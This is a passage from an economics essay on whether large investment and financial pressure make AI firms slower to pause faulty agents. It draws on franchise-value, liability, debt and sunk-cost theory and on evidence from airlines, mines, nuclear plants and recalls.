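The study measured franchise value at the start of each year and risk during the year, which makes it less likely that risk was driving franchise value. Banks are a special case, though, because deposit insurance gives depositors little reason to worry about a bank's risks. The owners' fear of losing the franchise therefore matters more than it would at other firms.

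A large investment does not always create franchise value. If a firm spends $10 billion on data centres and investors value them at $10 billion, it has more assets but no more franchise value. Competition can erode franchise value too. Gan (2004) describes models in which competing banks offer depositors higher interest rates and so reduce their own future profits. A price war among AI developers could have the same effect while their investment kept growing. American savings institutions in the 1980s show the danger of losing franchise value. They lost both capital and franchise value, and many used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Many failed, and taxpayers paid for the rescue.

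### Limited liability and borrowed money

So far, the model has assumed that the firm can pay its share of any loss. Under limited liability, owners lose at most their equity, which is the value of the firm after its debts. For a very large incident, the model should therefore use the smaller of the loss and the equity.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would not have to pay most of them.

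The same reasoning can stop a firm from pausing. Suppose the $25 million pause would remove a 1% chance of an accident for which the firm would owe $10 billion. The expected liability is $100 million, so a firm that could pay in full should pause. A firm with $2 billion in equity would lose only $20 million on average, so it should continue.

Limited liability rarely matters to a large firm when failures are costly but recoverable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. It could therefore pay for an incident of $100,000, or even $1 billion. A start-up that sells an agent built on another company's model could reach the limit of what it can pay after a few bad incidents.

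In Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for any harm it causes takes more care as its assets grow. Investment funded by shareholders should therefore make a firm more careful, if the people it harms can claim the assets it buys. They usually can't claim computers the firm has pledged to lenders, and the firm doesn't own the computers it rents. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, and its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was only $46 million, according to The Next Web. A firm can thus have very large computing commitments but few assets to compensate the people it harms.

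The legal rule also affects how much reason a firm has to be careful. Under strict liability a firm pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell finds that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking proper care frees them from liability. But he treats care as effort that does not use up the firm's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money, which is the more realistic assumption for a pause.

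Insurance could correct some of this, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the whole $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses that person would never have paid. Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions. An insurer can probably check whether an agent needs approval before deleting files, but would find it harder to judge how seriously managers take warnings.

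Debt can make owners prefer a risk that lowers the value of the whole firm. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, point out that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. The owner would gamble, because the owner would keep most of the gains if it succeeded and the lenders would bear most of the losses if it failed.

Suppose a firm owes $100 million and has a faulty agent. If it pauses the agent, the firm will be worth $112 million. If it keeps the agent running, there is a 90% chance that the firm will be worth $120 million and a 10% chance that an incident will reduce its value to $20 million.

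| Choice | Average value of the firm | Lenders' share | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $112m | $100m | $12m |
| Continue | $110m | $92m | $18m |

On average, continuing destroys $2 million of value, but the owners gain $6 million because the lenders lose $8 million. Jensen and Meckling compare the owners' shares to a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. The owners can buy back the firm by repaying the debt, or walk away if the firm is worth less than the debt. This right is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain.

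Lenders know this and protect themselves by charging more for the loan, so that the owners pay in advance for the risk that they will give in to the temptation, or by attaching conditions, such as limits on dividends and further borrowing. These conditions cannot cover every decision unless the lenders practically run the firm themselves, and few lenders would know when to switch off an AI agent. Fama and Miller thought the conflict probably unimportant in practice, because investments that raise a firm's value usually help its lenders too. Jensen and Meckling replied that its importance was an empirical question, and studies of debt and safety in other industries bear on it.

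### Missed payments and lost customers

Payments the firm owes whether or not it pauses drop out of the comparison only if it has the cash to make them. If a ten-day pause raises the chance of missing a payment by one percentage point, and default would cost the owners $2 billion, the expected cost of the pause rises by $20 million and the original threshold rises from 1.37 to 2.47 per million.

A firm can risk running short of cash even if it has no debt. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI had no debt but about $665 billion in purchase commitments, mostly for computing, according to financial statements reported by The Information and described by The Next Web. It spent $3.7 billion more than it took in during the first three months of the year. It has no bondholders for its owners to shift risk onto, as the table describes, but its suppliers would still lose money if it could not pay. The risk of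 running short also depends on how investors react. If a pause would worry them less than another incident would, that risk becomes a reason to pause.

A pause can keep costing a firm money long after it ends if customers move to competitors. If 5% of customers leave and stay away for the following year, the firm loses another $36.5 million, and its threshold rises to 3.37 per million. This is a risk for a firm with large commitments and customers on short contracts, which is how Kahn describes Anthropic. But customers can also leave after an incident, so a pause costs the most when rivals offer a similar agent and the public has not heard of the fault.

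This cost largely disappears if all competitors pause together. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but wants the other measures for slowing AI development to apply across the industry. A firm with a faulty product can rarely arrange a joint pause, unless the fault is in a model or cloud service that its rivals also use.

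### The value of waiting for information

A firm often has to decide whether to pause without knowing how serious a fault is. The economics of investment under uncertainty offers some guidance because it covers decisions that a firm can postpone but cannot undo.

Pindyck gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget now sells for $100, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so the right to wait is worth $86. Waiting has value because the firm cannot recover the $800 if it builds and the price falls. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found in simulations that the value of waiting can be large enough to change the decision.

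The argument can favour either choice after an AI incident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the incident was isolated and a 50% chance that it reveals a fault that will cost the firm $60 million over the year. A full repair costs $25 million, as before, and a two-day investigation would show which is true.

- If the firm repairs the agent at once, it pays $25 million.
- If it switches the agent off for two days to investigate, it loses $4 million in margin and has a 50% chance of needing the repair. The expected cost is $16.5 million.
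- If it investigates with the agent running, it risks only about $330,000 of damage in those two days. The expected cost is about $12.7 million.

On these numbers, leaving the agent on during the investigation is the cheapest choice, so a firm that does not pause immediately may just be waiting for information. But if the fault could cost the firm more than about $8 million within two days, for example by deleting many customers' records, the firm should switch the agent off before investigating.

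Withdrawing a product is harder to undo than pausing it. A firm that dismisses its specialists, gives up its data centre leases and loses its customers would have to pay to return, so it has a reason to keep an unprofitable product on the market while its prospects remain unclear. In *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, O'Brien and Folta found that uncertainty discouraged firms from leaving an industry only when the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable. It can therefore be rational for a firm that has invested heavily to delay withdrawal, but this gives much less support to refusing a ten-day pause, after which the firm still has its staff and equipment. Waiting also has disadvantages, which Pindyck says include lost income and the entry of competitors.

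### When past spending is a reason to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can rationally take sunk costs into account in many situations. They give three kinds of reason: what past spending reveals about the future, concern for reputation, and limits on money or time.

A firm that has spent six months trying to repair an agent has more reason to continue than it had at the start if its engineers have checked eight of ten possible causes, because they are probably close to finishing. But if they have spent that time trying the three most promising repairs without success, the problem is probably harder than they thought. In a passage that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes, McAfee and colleagues say that past spending should have no effect in their model only when the chance of success in the next period stays the same however much the firm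 has already spent.

Past spending can also be evidence of reasons that people have forgotten. *Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that sunk-cost effects arise partly from limited memory, and reports an experiment that gives the theory some support. A new manager who finds that a predecessor spent heavily on an agent might infer that the predecessor had good evidence for it. But heavy spending may equally be a sign that the project keeps running over budget.

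Reputation can justify some persistence. Customers will hesitate to rebuild their operations around an agent if its maker is known for abandoning products, but also if it is known for leaving dangerous faults in place. Reputation is therefore a stronger reason to repair an agent than to keep it on. Limited money is a more direct reason to persist, because a firm that has spent nearly everything on one system may be unable to afford a replacement, even if it now regrets its choice.

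None of these reasons makes the amount spent important in itself. Past attempts to repair an agent may help a manager a good deal in predicting whether it will delete another database, but the cost of a data centre is almost no help. To check whether the amount spent is influencing the decision, the manager can ask whether a newcomer with the same evidence, cash and customers would make the same decision without knowing the total.

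Continuing a project is sometimes rational for the managers but bad for the firm. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* suggests that this is common in large organisations and cites Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster, but political and legal difficulties kept both Britain and France from pulling out. An executive who promoted an AI agent may similarly lose their job if the firm withdraws the agent. Psychological attachment to past spending can also lead managers to persist.

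Investment affects the decision through several channels, so finding that heavily invested firms pause less often would not by itself show which channel was responsible. However, the channels predict different patterns of behaviour.

| Channel | Effect on incident tolerance | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost alone | None | Firms with similar revenue and equipment respond alike, even if one paid far more for the equipment |
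| Capacity costs that no longer stop in a pause | Raises it | A firm delays launches readily before it reserves computers and rarely afterwards, unless it can rent them out |
| Scale | Slightly lowers it per task | Larger services pause for faults that smaller ones leave alone at the same failure rate |
| Franchise value | Lowers it | A firm becomes stricter as its expected profits grow, especially about incidents likely to become public |
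| Limited liability | Raises it for losses larger than equity | Poorly funded sellers keep running agents that richer sellers restrict because of rare, very large losses |
| Risk-shifting under debt | Raises it, mostly near insolvency | A firm becomes more lenient as its debts approach its total value, with revenue unchanged |
| Missed payments | Raises it when cash is short | Pauses become rarer before large payments fall due and more common after new funding |
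| Rivals' gains | Raises it | A firm pauses more readily when its competitors are offline too, or when customers cannot easily switch |
| Value of waiting | Either | A firm investigates with the agent on when damage builds slowly, and off when it could come all at once |
| Information from past spending | Either | Decisions follow the progress of the repair, and a new manager with the same evidence makes the same choice |

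## Evidence from other industries on financial pressure and safety

Economists have tested several of these channels in airlines, factories, mines and power stations, which have kept accident records for decades. They mostly count accidents, injuries or recalls, not decisions to pause, so their results are only indirect evidence of incident tolerance. A firm that has more accidents after it borrows may have spent less on prevention, or its managers may have seen the warning signs and carried on. Most studies compare firms by profit, cash or debt, because it is hard to find firms that differ only in how much they have invested.

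### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. By using the previous year's figure, she avoided mistaking the cost of an accident for its cause. Her model was a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events:

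*expected accidents = flights × exp(b × margin + other factors)*

The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of its flights that were international, and the year.

Airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents when their margins were 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely that the whole pattern comes from well-managed airlines being both more profitable and safer.

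The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests the largest may find it easier to raise money, or the regulator may watch them more closely. The accident data were too sparse to establish this difference between small and large airlines, so she also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but higher profits went with more reported incidents at the largest. However, airlines reported these incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report a larger share of its incidents.

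Rose's main measure leaves out interest, so it shows the effect of low profits, not debt. When she added a measure of how easily each airline could pay its interest, the results were mixed. A later study by Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Limited liability should matter most at such airlines because their owners have little left to lose.

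Newer data also show a more complicated link with profits. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to Brigham Young University, that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely. Rose's model could not have shown this pattern because it allowed accidents only to rise or only to fall with profits. One possible reason for the pattern is that managers are most tempted to make small savings on safety when they can still reach the goal.

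Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines' service, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, got worse when they were in financial distress, but that bankruptcy itself had a different effect. The analysis allowed for the possibility that poor service also causes financial trouble. The paper treats quality as a choice between cash now and revenue later, since an airline that saves money on baggage handling today may lose customers next year. Because the study measures service rather than safety, it provides limited evidence about accidents. But airlines can repair or pay for service failures, so these may be a better guide to most AI incidents than plane crashes are.

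### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

The most detailed evidence on debt and safety comes from workplace injuries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched American injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the financial accounts of 2,251 firms, giving 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces. For their main comparison, they used workplaces that appeared at least twice, so they could track changes at each site, and controlled for industry and state trends.

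Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the firms had borrowed to pay for accidents. The analysis also held constant each firm's capital expenditure, total assets and share of assets in buildings and equipment, so the effect comes from how firms paid for their investment, not from how much they invested.

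Firms don't borrow at random, though. A firm might borrow and have more injuries because it is growing quickly and its new staff are inexperienced. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits, compared with similar firms that had none.
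- When credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, some firms happened to have a lot of debt due for repayment. Their injuries rose compared with those of other firms.
- Between 2002 and 2009 the price of oil swung widely. When it rose, injuries fell at workplaces that belonged to oil companies but did not produce oil.

For a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, the effects range from 8.4% to 11.9% of the average injury rate. Cohn and Wardlaw observed smaller changes in the first two cases, about 2–3%, because those events moved cash flow by less than one standard deviation. Each test also has weaknesses. The oil test uses only 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms, and injury trends in the two groups of firms already differed before the credit crisis. But a single hidden cause is a less likely explanation because it would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

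Firms cut safety spending even though injuries are expensive for them. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many assumptions, that each injury costs a firm about $99,000 in lost value. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms short of cash often pay their lenders at the expense of claims that are harder to value or take longer to pay off. An AI firm's spending on monitoring or agent testing has the same disadvantage, because nobody can say exactly which incidents it prevented.

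Lenders can make the problem worse. They protect themselves from reckless owners with loan conditions called covenants, and they gain more say in how a firm is run when it breaks one. But *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety gets worse for ordinary employees after lenders intervene, because the lenders press the firm to cut costs. Those cuts may include safety spending, even if the lenders also stop the owners from taking reckless risks.

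Filer and Golbe (2003), by contrast, found that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample and did not follow the same workplaces over time, and that a firm can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. Debt might also force managers to run a firm more efficiently, which could reduce accidents.

### Debt and product recalls

Most AI incidents harm customers or outsiders rather than a firm's own workers, so product recalls are a closer comparison than workplace injuries. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether financial pressure caused the recalls, they used two events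 that cut cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at firms with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began. Cohn and Wardlaw found the same pattern for injuries.

A recall is an ambiguous measure of safety because it shows both that a product was faulty and that somebody acted on the fault. Suppose an indebted firm makes 20 faulty products and recalls half of them, while a richer rival makes ten and recalls them all. Both have ten recalls, although the indebted firm is twice as prone to faults and much more tolerant of them. If debt makes firms slower to recall, recall counts understate its effect on faults. They could also overstate it, since an indebted firm might recall sooner for fear of a lawsuit it could not afford.

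### Pressure from shareholders

A firm with little debt can still be under financial pressure. Stock analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies each quarter, and a company's share price tends to fall if it misses the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or just beat the forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The study used 14 years of American injury records for individual workplaces, according to EHS Today's *Financial Goals Directly Impact Employee Safety* (2017).

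*Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017) reports that firms that only just met earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12% higher than other firms. These firms gave employees more work and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The gap was smaller where unions were strong, where the government was a large customer, and where injuries raised the firm's insurance premiums more, all cases in which someone could penalize the firm for poor safety.

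This comparison can't fully rule out other explanations, because firms that narrowly meet their forecasts may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. But the result fits Madsen's finding that airlines had more accidents when they were close to their profit goals. Both results suggest that an AI firm would be most tempted to delay a pause when pausing would make it miss a target it could otherwise meet. A firm already certain to miss the target would have less reason to delay.

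### When expensive equipment makes firms more careful

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that a costly asset can make its owner more careful. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

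*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at nuclear reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. This difference-in-differences method removes any trend common to both groups. Safety improved at the sold reactors. Their workers received less radiation, and they had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions. The safety estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Davis and Wolfram found that electricity output also rose by 10 percentage points after the same sales.

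Hausman's proposed explanation is that an outage costs an independent owner a great deal. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner earns a large margin on each hour of operation and loses that margin whenever a safety problem shuts the plant. Regulated utilities also owned very expensive reactors, but they lost less when a reactor stood idle and so had weaker reasons to avoid outages. The size of the investment therefore does not explain the difference between the two groups.

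Hausman notes that the mechanism depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that it may fail when a plant is about to close, because the owner has few future profits to protect. She also had to assume that the risk of a catastrophe rises and falls with the smaller events she counted, because nobody can measure that risk directly.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices to study American mines. A higher price makes each hour of production more valuable, and it substantially raised both injuries and breaches of safety rules. Events that gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable lowered injury rates. These results separate two effects that most studies combine. A shortage of money makes a mine more dangerous, and so does a high cost of stopping work. When prices rose, the higher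 cost of stopping outweighed the safety benefit of having more money.

Both the reactors and the mines stood to lose more money by stopping, yet safety improved at the reactors and worsened at the mines. This is probably because a serious fault shuts down a reactor, whereas most of a mine usually keeps working after one miner is injured. Car factories resemble the mines because a defect leaves the factory inside the car while production continues. In *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, Shah, Ball and Netessine linked seven years of production records from North American assembly lines to later recalls, and identified running a plant close to full capacity as one cause of those recalls.

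The pause model can include this difference. Suppose each incident also stops the whole service for *h* days. The firm then loses *h·m·n* in margin as well as its share of the damage, and the threshold becomes:

*p*\* = (*d·m* + *F/n*) / (*T*·(*s·L* + *h·m·n*))

The margin *m* now appears on both sides of the division, because a higher margin makes a pause more expensive but also makes each incident more expensive. In the earlier example, a firm that had paid for its computing capacity lost $2.00 on each task it could not carry out, compared with $0.50 for a firm that had not yet paid. With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds per million tasks are:

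| Stoppage caused by each incident | Before paying for capacity | After paying for capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| 2.4 hours | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| One day | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Paying for capacity makes the firm more tolerant of incidents if they never interrupt the service, but less tolerant if each one stops it for a day. With the invented numbers used here, the effect reverses when each stoppage lasts 2.4 hours. Other numbers would change that threshold, but long enough stoppages would still make the firm stricter.

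AI firms have both incidents that stop their own revenue and incidents that mainly harm others. A firm with expensive data centres has a strong reason to prevent the first kind, such as a fault that takes a chatbot offline. In the second kind, an agent might delete a customer's database or enter a third party's system but keep working for everyone else, so the firm keeps earning from its data centres unless the customer leaves or an authority intervenes. Heavy investment may therefore make AI services more reliable while making firms slower to act on the harm their agents do to others.

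### Who owes the money in AI

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) puts debt's share of AI capital expenditure at a third, though the Goldman Sachs figure it links to is a forecast for 2027. Lenders have already become more cautious. Firms worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September 2026, down from $113 billion in June, and the head of JPMorgan confirmed that the bank was tightening credit.

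CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out computers for AI), has been under the most visible strain. It borrowed heavily to build its business. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures that put its liabilities at $72 billion and its data centres at 51. In October investors demanded a yield of more than 15% to hold some of its bonds, and the bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would fail to meet its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market irrational.

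That yield does not change what CoreWeave pays on its existing loans. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of the company's debt carries interest of around 7%, because customers with excellent credit ratings back most of it. But each new $1 billion borrowed at 15% instead of 7% would add $80 million a year in interest. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) estimates that CoreWeave's plans work only if it can borrow at about 6%.

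CoreWeave also depends on customers who could leave before it has repaid its lenders. It signs data centre leases of 15 years or more but rents out the computers for shorter periods. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) notes that Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. CoreWeave has some protection because the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to buy its unsold capacity until 2032.

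Oracle is in a stronger position because it also has a large software business, but it spends more cash than it generates. Mills reports that about $18 billion in bank loans for one of its data centre campuses fell far enough in price for traders to class them as stressed. The investment firm Pimco put $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026 and had sold about half of it by late October.

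It is not always clear whether a company is borrowing or using its own cash. Meta built its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a separate venture. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The venture borrowed roughly $27 billion, about 90% of the project's value, and has $1.12 available for every $1 it owes. Meta can end its leases every four years, but must make up the difference if the buildings then sell for less than an agreed price. The rating agency S&P has given a negative outlook to Meta and to the separate ventures that borrowed for Hyperion and another Meta data centre. Schmedders warns that even a cut in a large customer's spending plans could reduce the value of several such investments at once. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November.

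### Borrowers and cash-rich firms compared

If the injury studies apply to AI, a company such as CoreWeave should be more likely to cut spending on maintenance, security and staff than Microsoft, whose free cash flow is still positive. Rose's results also support this, since profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. But the expected difference is modest. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose 5.6% with a large increase in debt, whereas doubling the number of tasks a service performs would roughly double its incidents.

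CoreWeave also makes few of the most important decisions, because it rents out computers and the developer whose agent runs on them decides whether to switch the agent off. If a developer pauses an agent but keeps paying for the computers, CoreWeave loses no revenue. Its own failures are more likely to be outages and security breaches. It can lose revenue in an outage, and perhaps a customer whose payments it needs, so its debts may give it more reason to keep its service reliable, as long as it has the money for repairs.

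Financial pressure on a developer comes through its computing contracts. OpenAI would look safe by a standard measure of debt, but its purchase commitments could leave it as short of cash as an indebted manufacturer. Mills reports that Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the third quarter despite its large commitments. For developers, the cash left after required payments is probably a better guide to financial pressure than debt or total investment.

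Companies with plenty of cash have other reasons to keep a faulty agent running. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that a listed company could delay a pause to meet a quarterly forecast. If AI firms behave like the mines that Charles and colleagues studied, strong demand will discourage even rich firms from pausing, because each hour of service earns more. A fall in demand would make a pause cheaper for every firm but leave indebted firms short of cash, so it might make the richest firms stricter about incidents and the most indebted ones more lenient.

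No study appears to have measured the effect of debt on AI incidents. The credit squeeze of autumn 2026 may make one possible. Researchers could compare firms that had large repayments due in those months with firms that did not, as Cohn and Wardlaw did for 2008, to see whether incidents or response times changed. They would have a few dozen firms at most, many sharing suppliers and customers. They would also face Rose's problem with airline incidents, because firms decide how much to report, and a firm trying to reassure its lenders has a reason to report less.

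## Escalation of commitment and whether larger stakes strengthen it

Escalation of commitment is an error of judgement in which people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. By contrast, a firm that is short of cash or earning a high margin may take risks that its managers understand. At an AI firm, a manager might keep a faulty agent running because the firm has spent billions on it, although that spending does not affect whether the agent will fail again. Escalation could explain a link between investment and incident tolerance only if it grew with the amount spent and made people accept more harm, not just spend more money.

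### Responsibility for a bad decision

Staw (1976) reported the founding experiment on escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. About 240 business students each played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research, and the rest were told that a predecessor had already chosen. All then read five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or continued to decline, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

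Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the previously chosen division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million. So bad results led to much more spending only when the student was responsible for the original decision.

If Staw's finding holds at AI firms, the executive who launched an agent would be slower to withdraw it than a successor with the same evidence. But the first investment in his experiment was always $10 million, so the results can't show whether a larger one would have had a stronger effect.

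### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending more directly. They asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor had just brought out a faster and cheaper one. Some students read that the project was 90% complete and decided whether to spend the last $1 million of its $10 million research budget. Others decided whether to spend $1 million on a project that had not begun. Two other groups judged the same choices for someone else's company.

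| Whose company | Project 90% complete: would spend | Project not begun: would spend |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Somebody else's | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Personal responsibility made some difference, but most of the effect remained without it. The students in the first column also had a nearly finished plane, which gave them a reason to continue that those in the second lacked.

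In a separate test, students whose plane was 90% complete gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those who had not started. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or whether people became optimistic to justify continuing.

They also ran a field experiment in which a university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers the full price of $15 or gave them a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because the sample was only 54 people and neither discount group's difference from the full-price group would reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. People who had paid $13 also went about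 as often as those who had paid $8, although the larger payment should have had a stronger effect.

Another well-known result from Arkes and Blumer has a different possible explanation. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Just over half chose the $100 trip. But when Arkes and Blumer told a new group to imagine that they had won the choice of trips in a radio contest, about half still chose the one worth $100. That group had spent nothing, so at least some people probably took the price as a sign of quality.

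### Why people might persist

Staw explains escalation as self-justification. Stopping would mean admitting the original decision was wrong, and investing more money lets people keep believing it was right. This predicts that a new manager will be less attached to a project than the person who started it.

Arkes and Blumer attribute escalation more to a dislike of waste. In 1981 two American senators argued for finishing a waterway because stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already spent. The same dislike can discourage people from replacing something they have just bought. When students imagined that they had just bought new delivery trucks, 77% would buy a bankrupt competitor's superior printing press for $10,000. Only 53% would do so if they had just bought a new press of their own, even though the proportional improvement was the same. A firm that had just trained an expensive model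 might be similarly reluctant to switch to a safer one.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reproduced two of three studies from later work by Arkes. But *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people who had put effort into a task were more likely to persist even when stopping would waste nothing.

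Loss framing is a third explanation. It comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is proportional to its square root, and a firm has lost $100 million on an agent. That loss causes 10 units of pain. The firm can spend another $21 million, which will either bring in $121 million and cancel the whole loss or achieve nothing and raise the pain to 11 units. If *q* is the chance of success, a manager who wants to minimise expected pain will continue when

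*11 × (1 − q) < 10*

This holds whenever *q* is above 9%. But the new spending makes money on average only if *q* is above 17%, so when *q* is between 9% and 17%, the manager takes a bet that loses money on average. People also especially dislike sure losses, which makes stopping look even worse.

Prospect theory predicts that larger sums matter. After a loss of $400 million, the same $21 million would add only about half a unit of pain instead of one. But this assumes the manager still measures losses from the start of the project. A manager who has accepted the old loss and counts afresh would not feel this pressure.

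People may also want to finish what they have nearly finished. This can be sensible, since a project that needs only $1 million more may be worth completing even if nobody would start it from scratch. An agent already in use is no longer a project to complete, so this motive probably affects a firm's decision to launch an agent with a known fault more than a later decision to pause it.

Finally, people may persist because others are watching. Participants in the waste-free experiments were more likely to continue when they thought a partner could see their decision, although the researchers had not predicted this. An executive who has promised investors rapid growth has a much larger audience. Participants also persisted more when the partner had invested the effort, which suggests that a new manager might continue a project because a predecessor had invested in it.

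### Whether the effect grows with the sum

Garland (1990) is the main source for the idea that larger investments produce more escalation. He used the radar plane scenario again but varied how much of the research budget the company had spent. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) report in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that willingness to invest more rose linearly with the proportion spent.

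However, a company that has spent more of its budget has usually also finished more of the work. Conlon and Garland (1993) therefore varied the two separately, for example by describing projects that had used most of their budget but were far from complete. Completion affected people's decisions, but money spent did not. In later work, they again concluded that much of the apparent effect of past spending came from being close to completion.

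Garland and Newport (1991) separated the absolute sum spent from its share of the budget and found that only the share mattered. If that holds for AI, the very large totals at the biggest companies are weak evidence of how attached their managers are to any one product. A start-up that has spent $18 million of its $20 million on a single agent might feel more pressure to continue than Alphabet, whose commitments of more than $1 trillion cover many products and can be put to other uses.

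Experience may also make people stop sooner. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) presented petroleum geologists with oil exploration projects in which earlier wells had been dry. The geologists became less willing to pay for the next well as the number of dry wells increased. Each dry well had cost money, but it was also evidence that there was no oil. Repeated incidents with an AI agent resemble dry wells in this respect, and engineers who treat them as evidence should become stricter as the cost rises.

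Heath (1995) found that people can stop a project too early because they set a mental budget and quit when they reach it, even if a little more money would bring a good return. Suppose a firm budgets $500 million for an agent and has spent it all, but a $5 million repair would let the agent earn another $50 million. A manager following Heath's pattern might abandon the agent. People were more likely to overspend when they had set no budget or found their costs hard to track. AI firms may therefore be more likely to overspend on an agent when its cost is hard to separate from a shared bill for chips and data centres.

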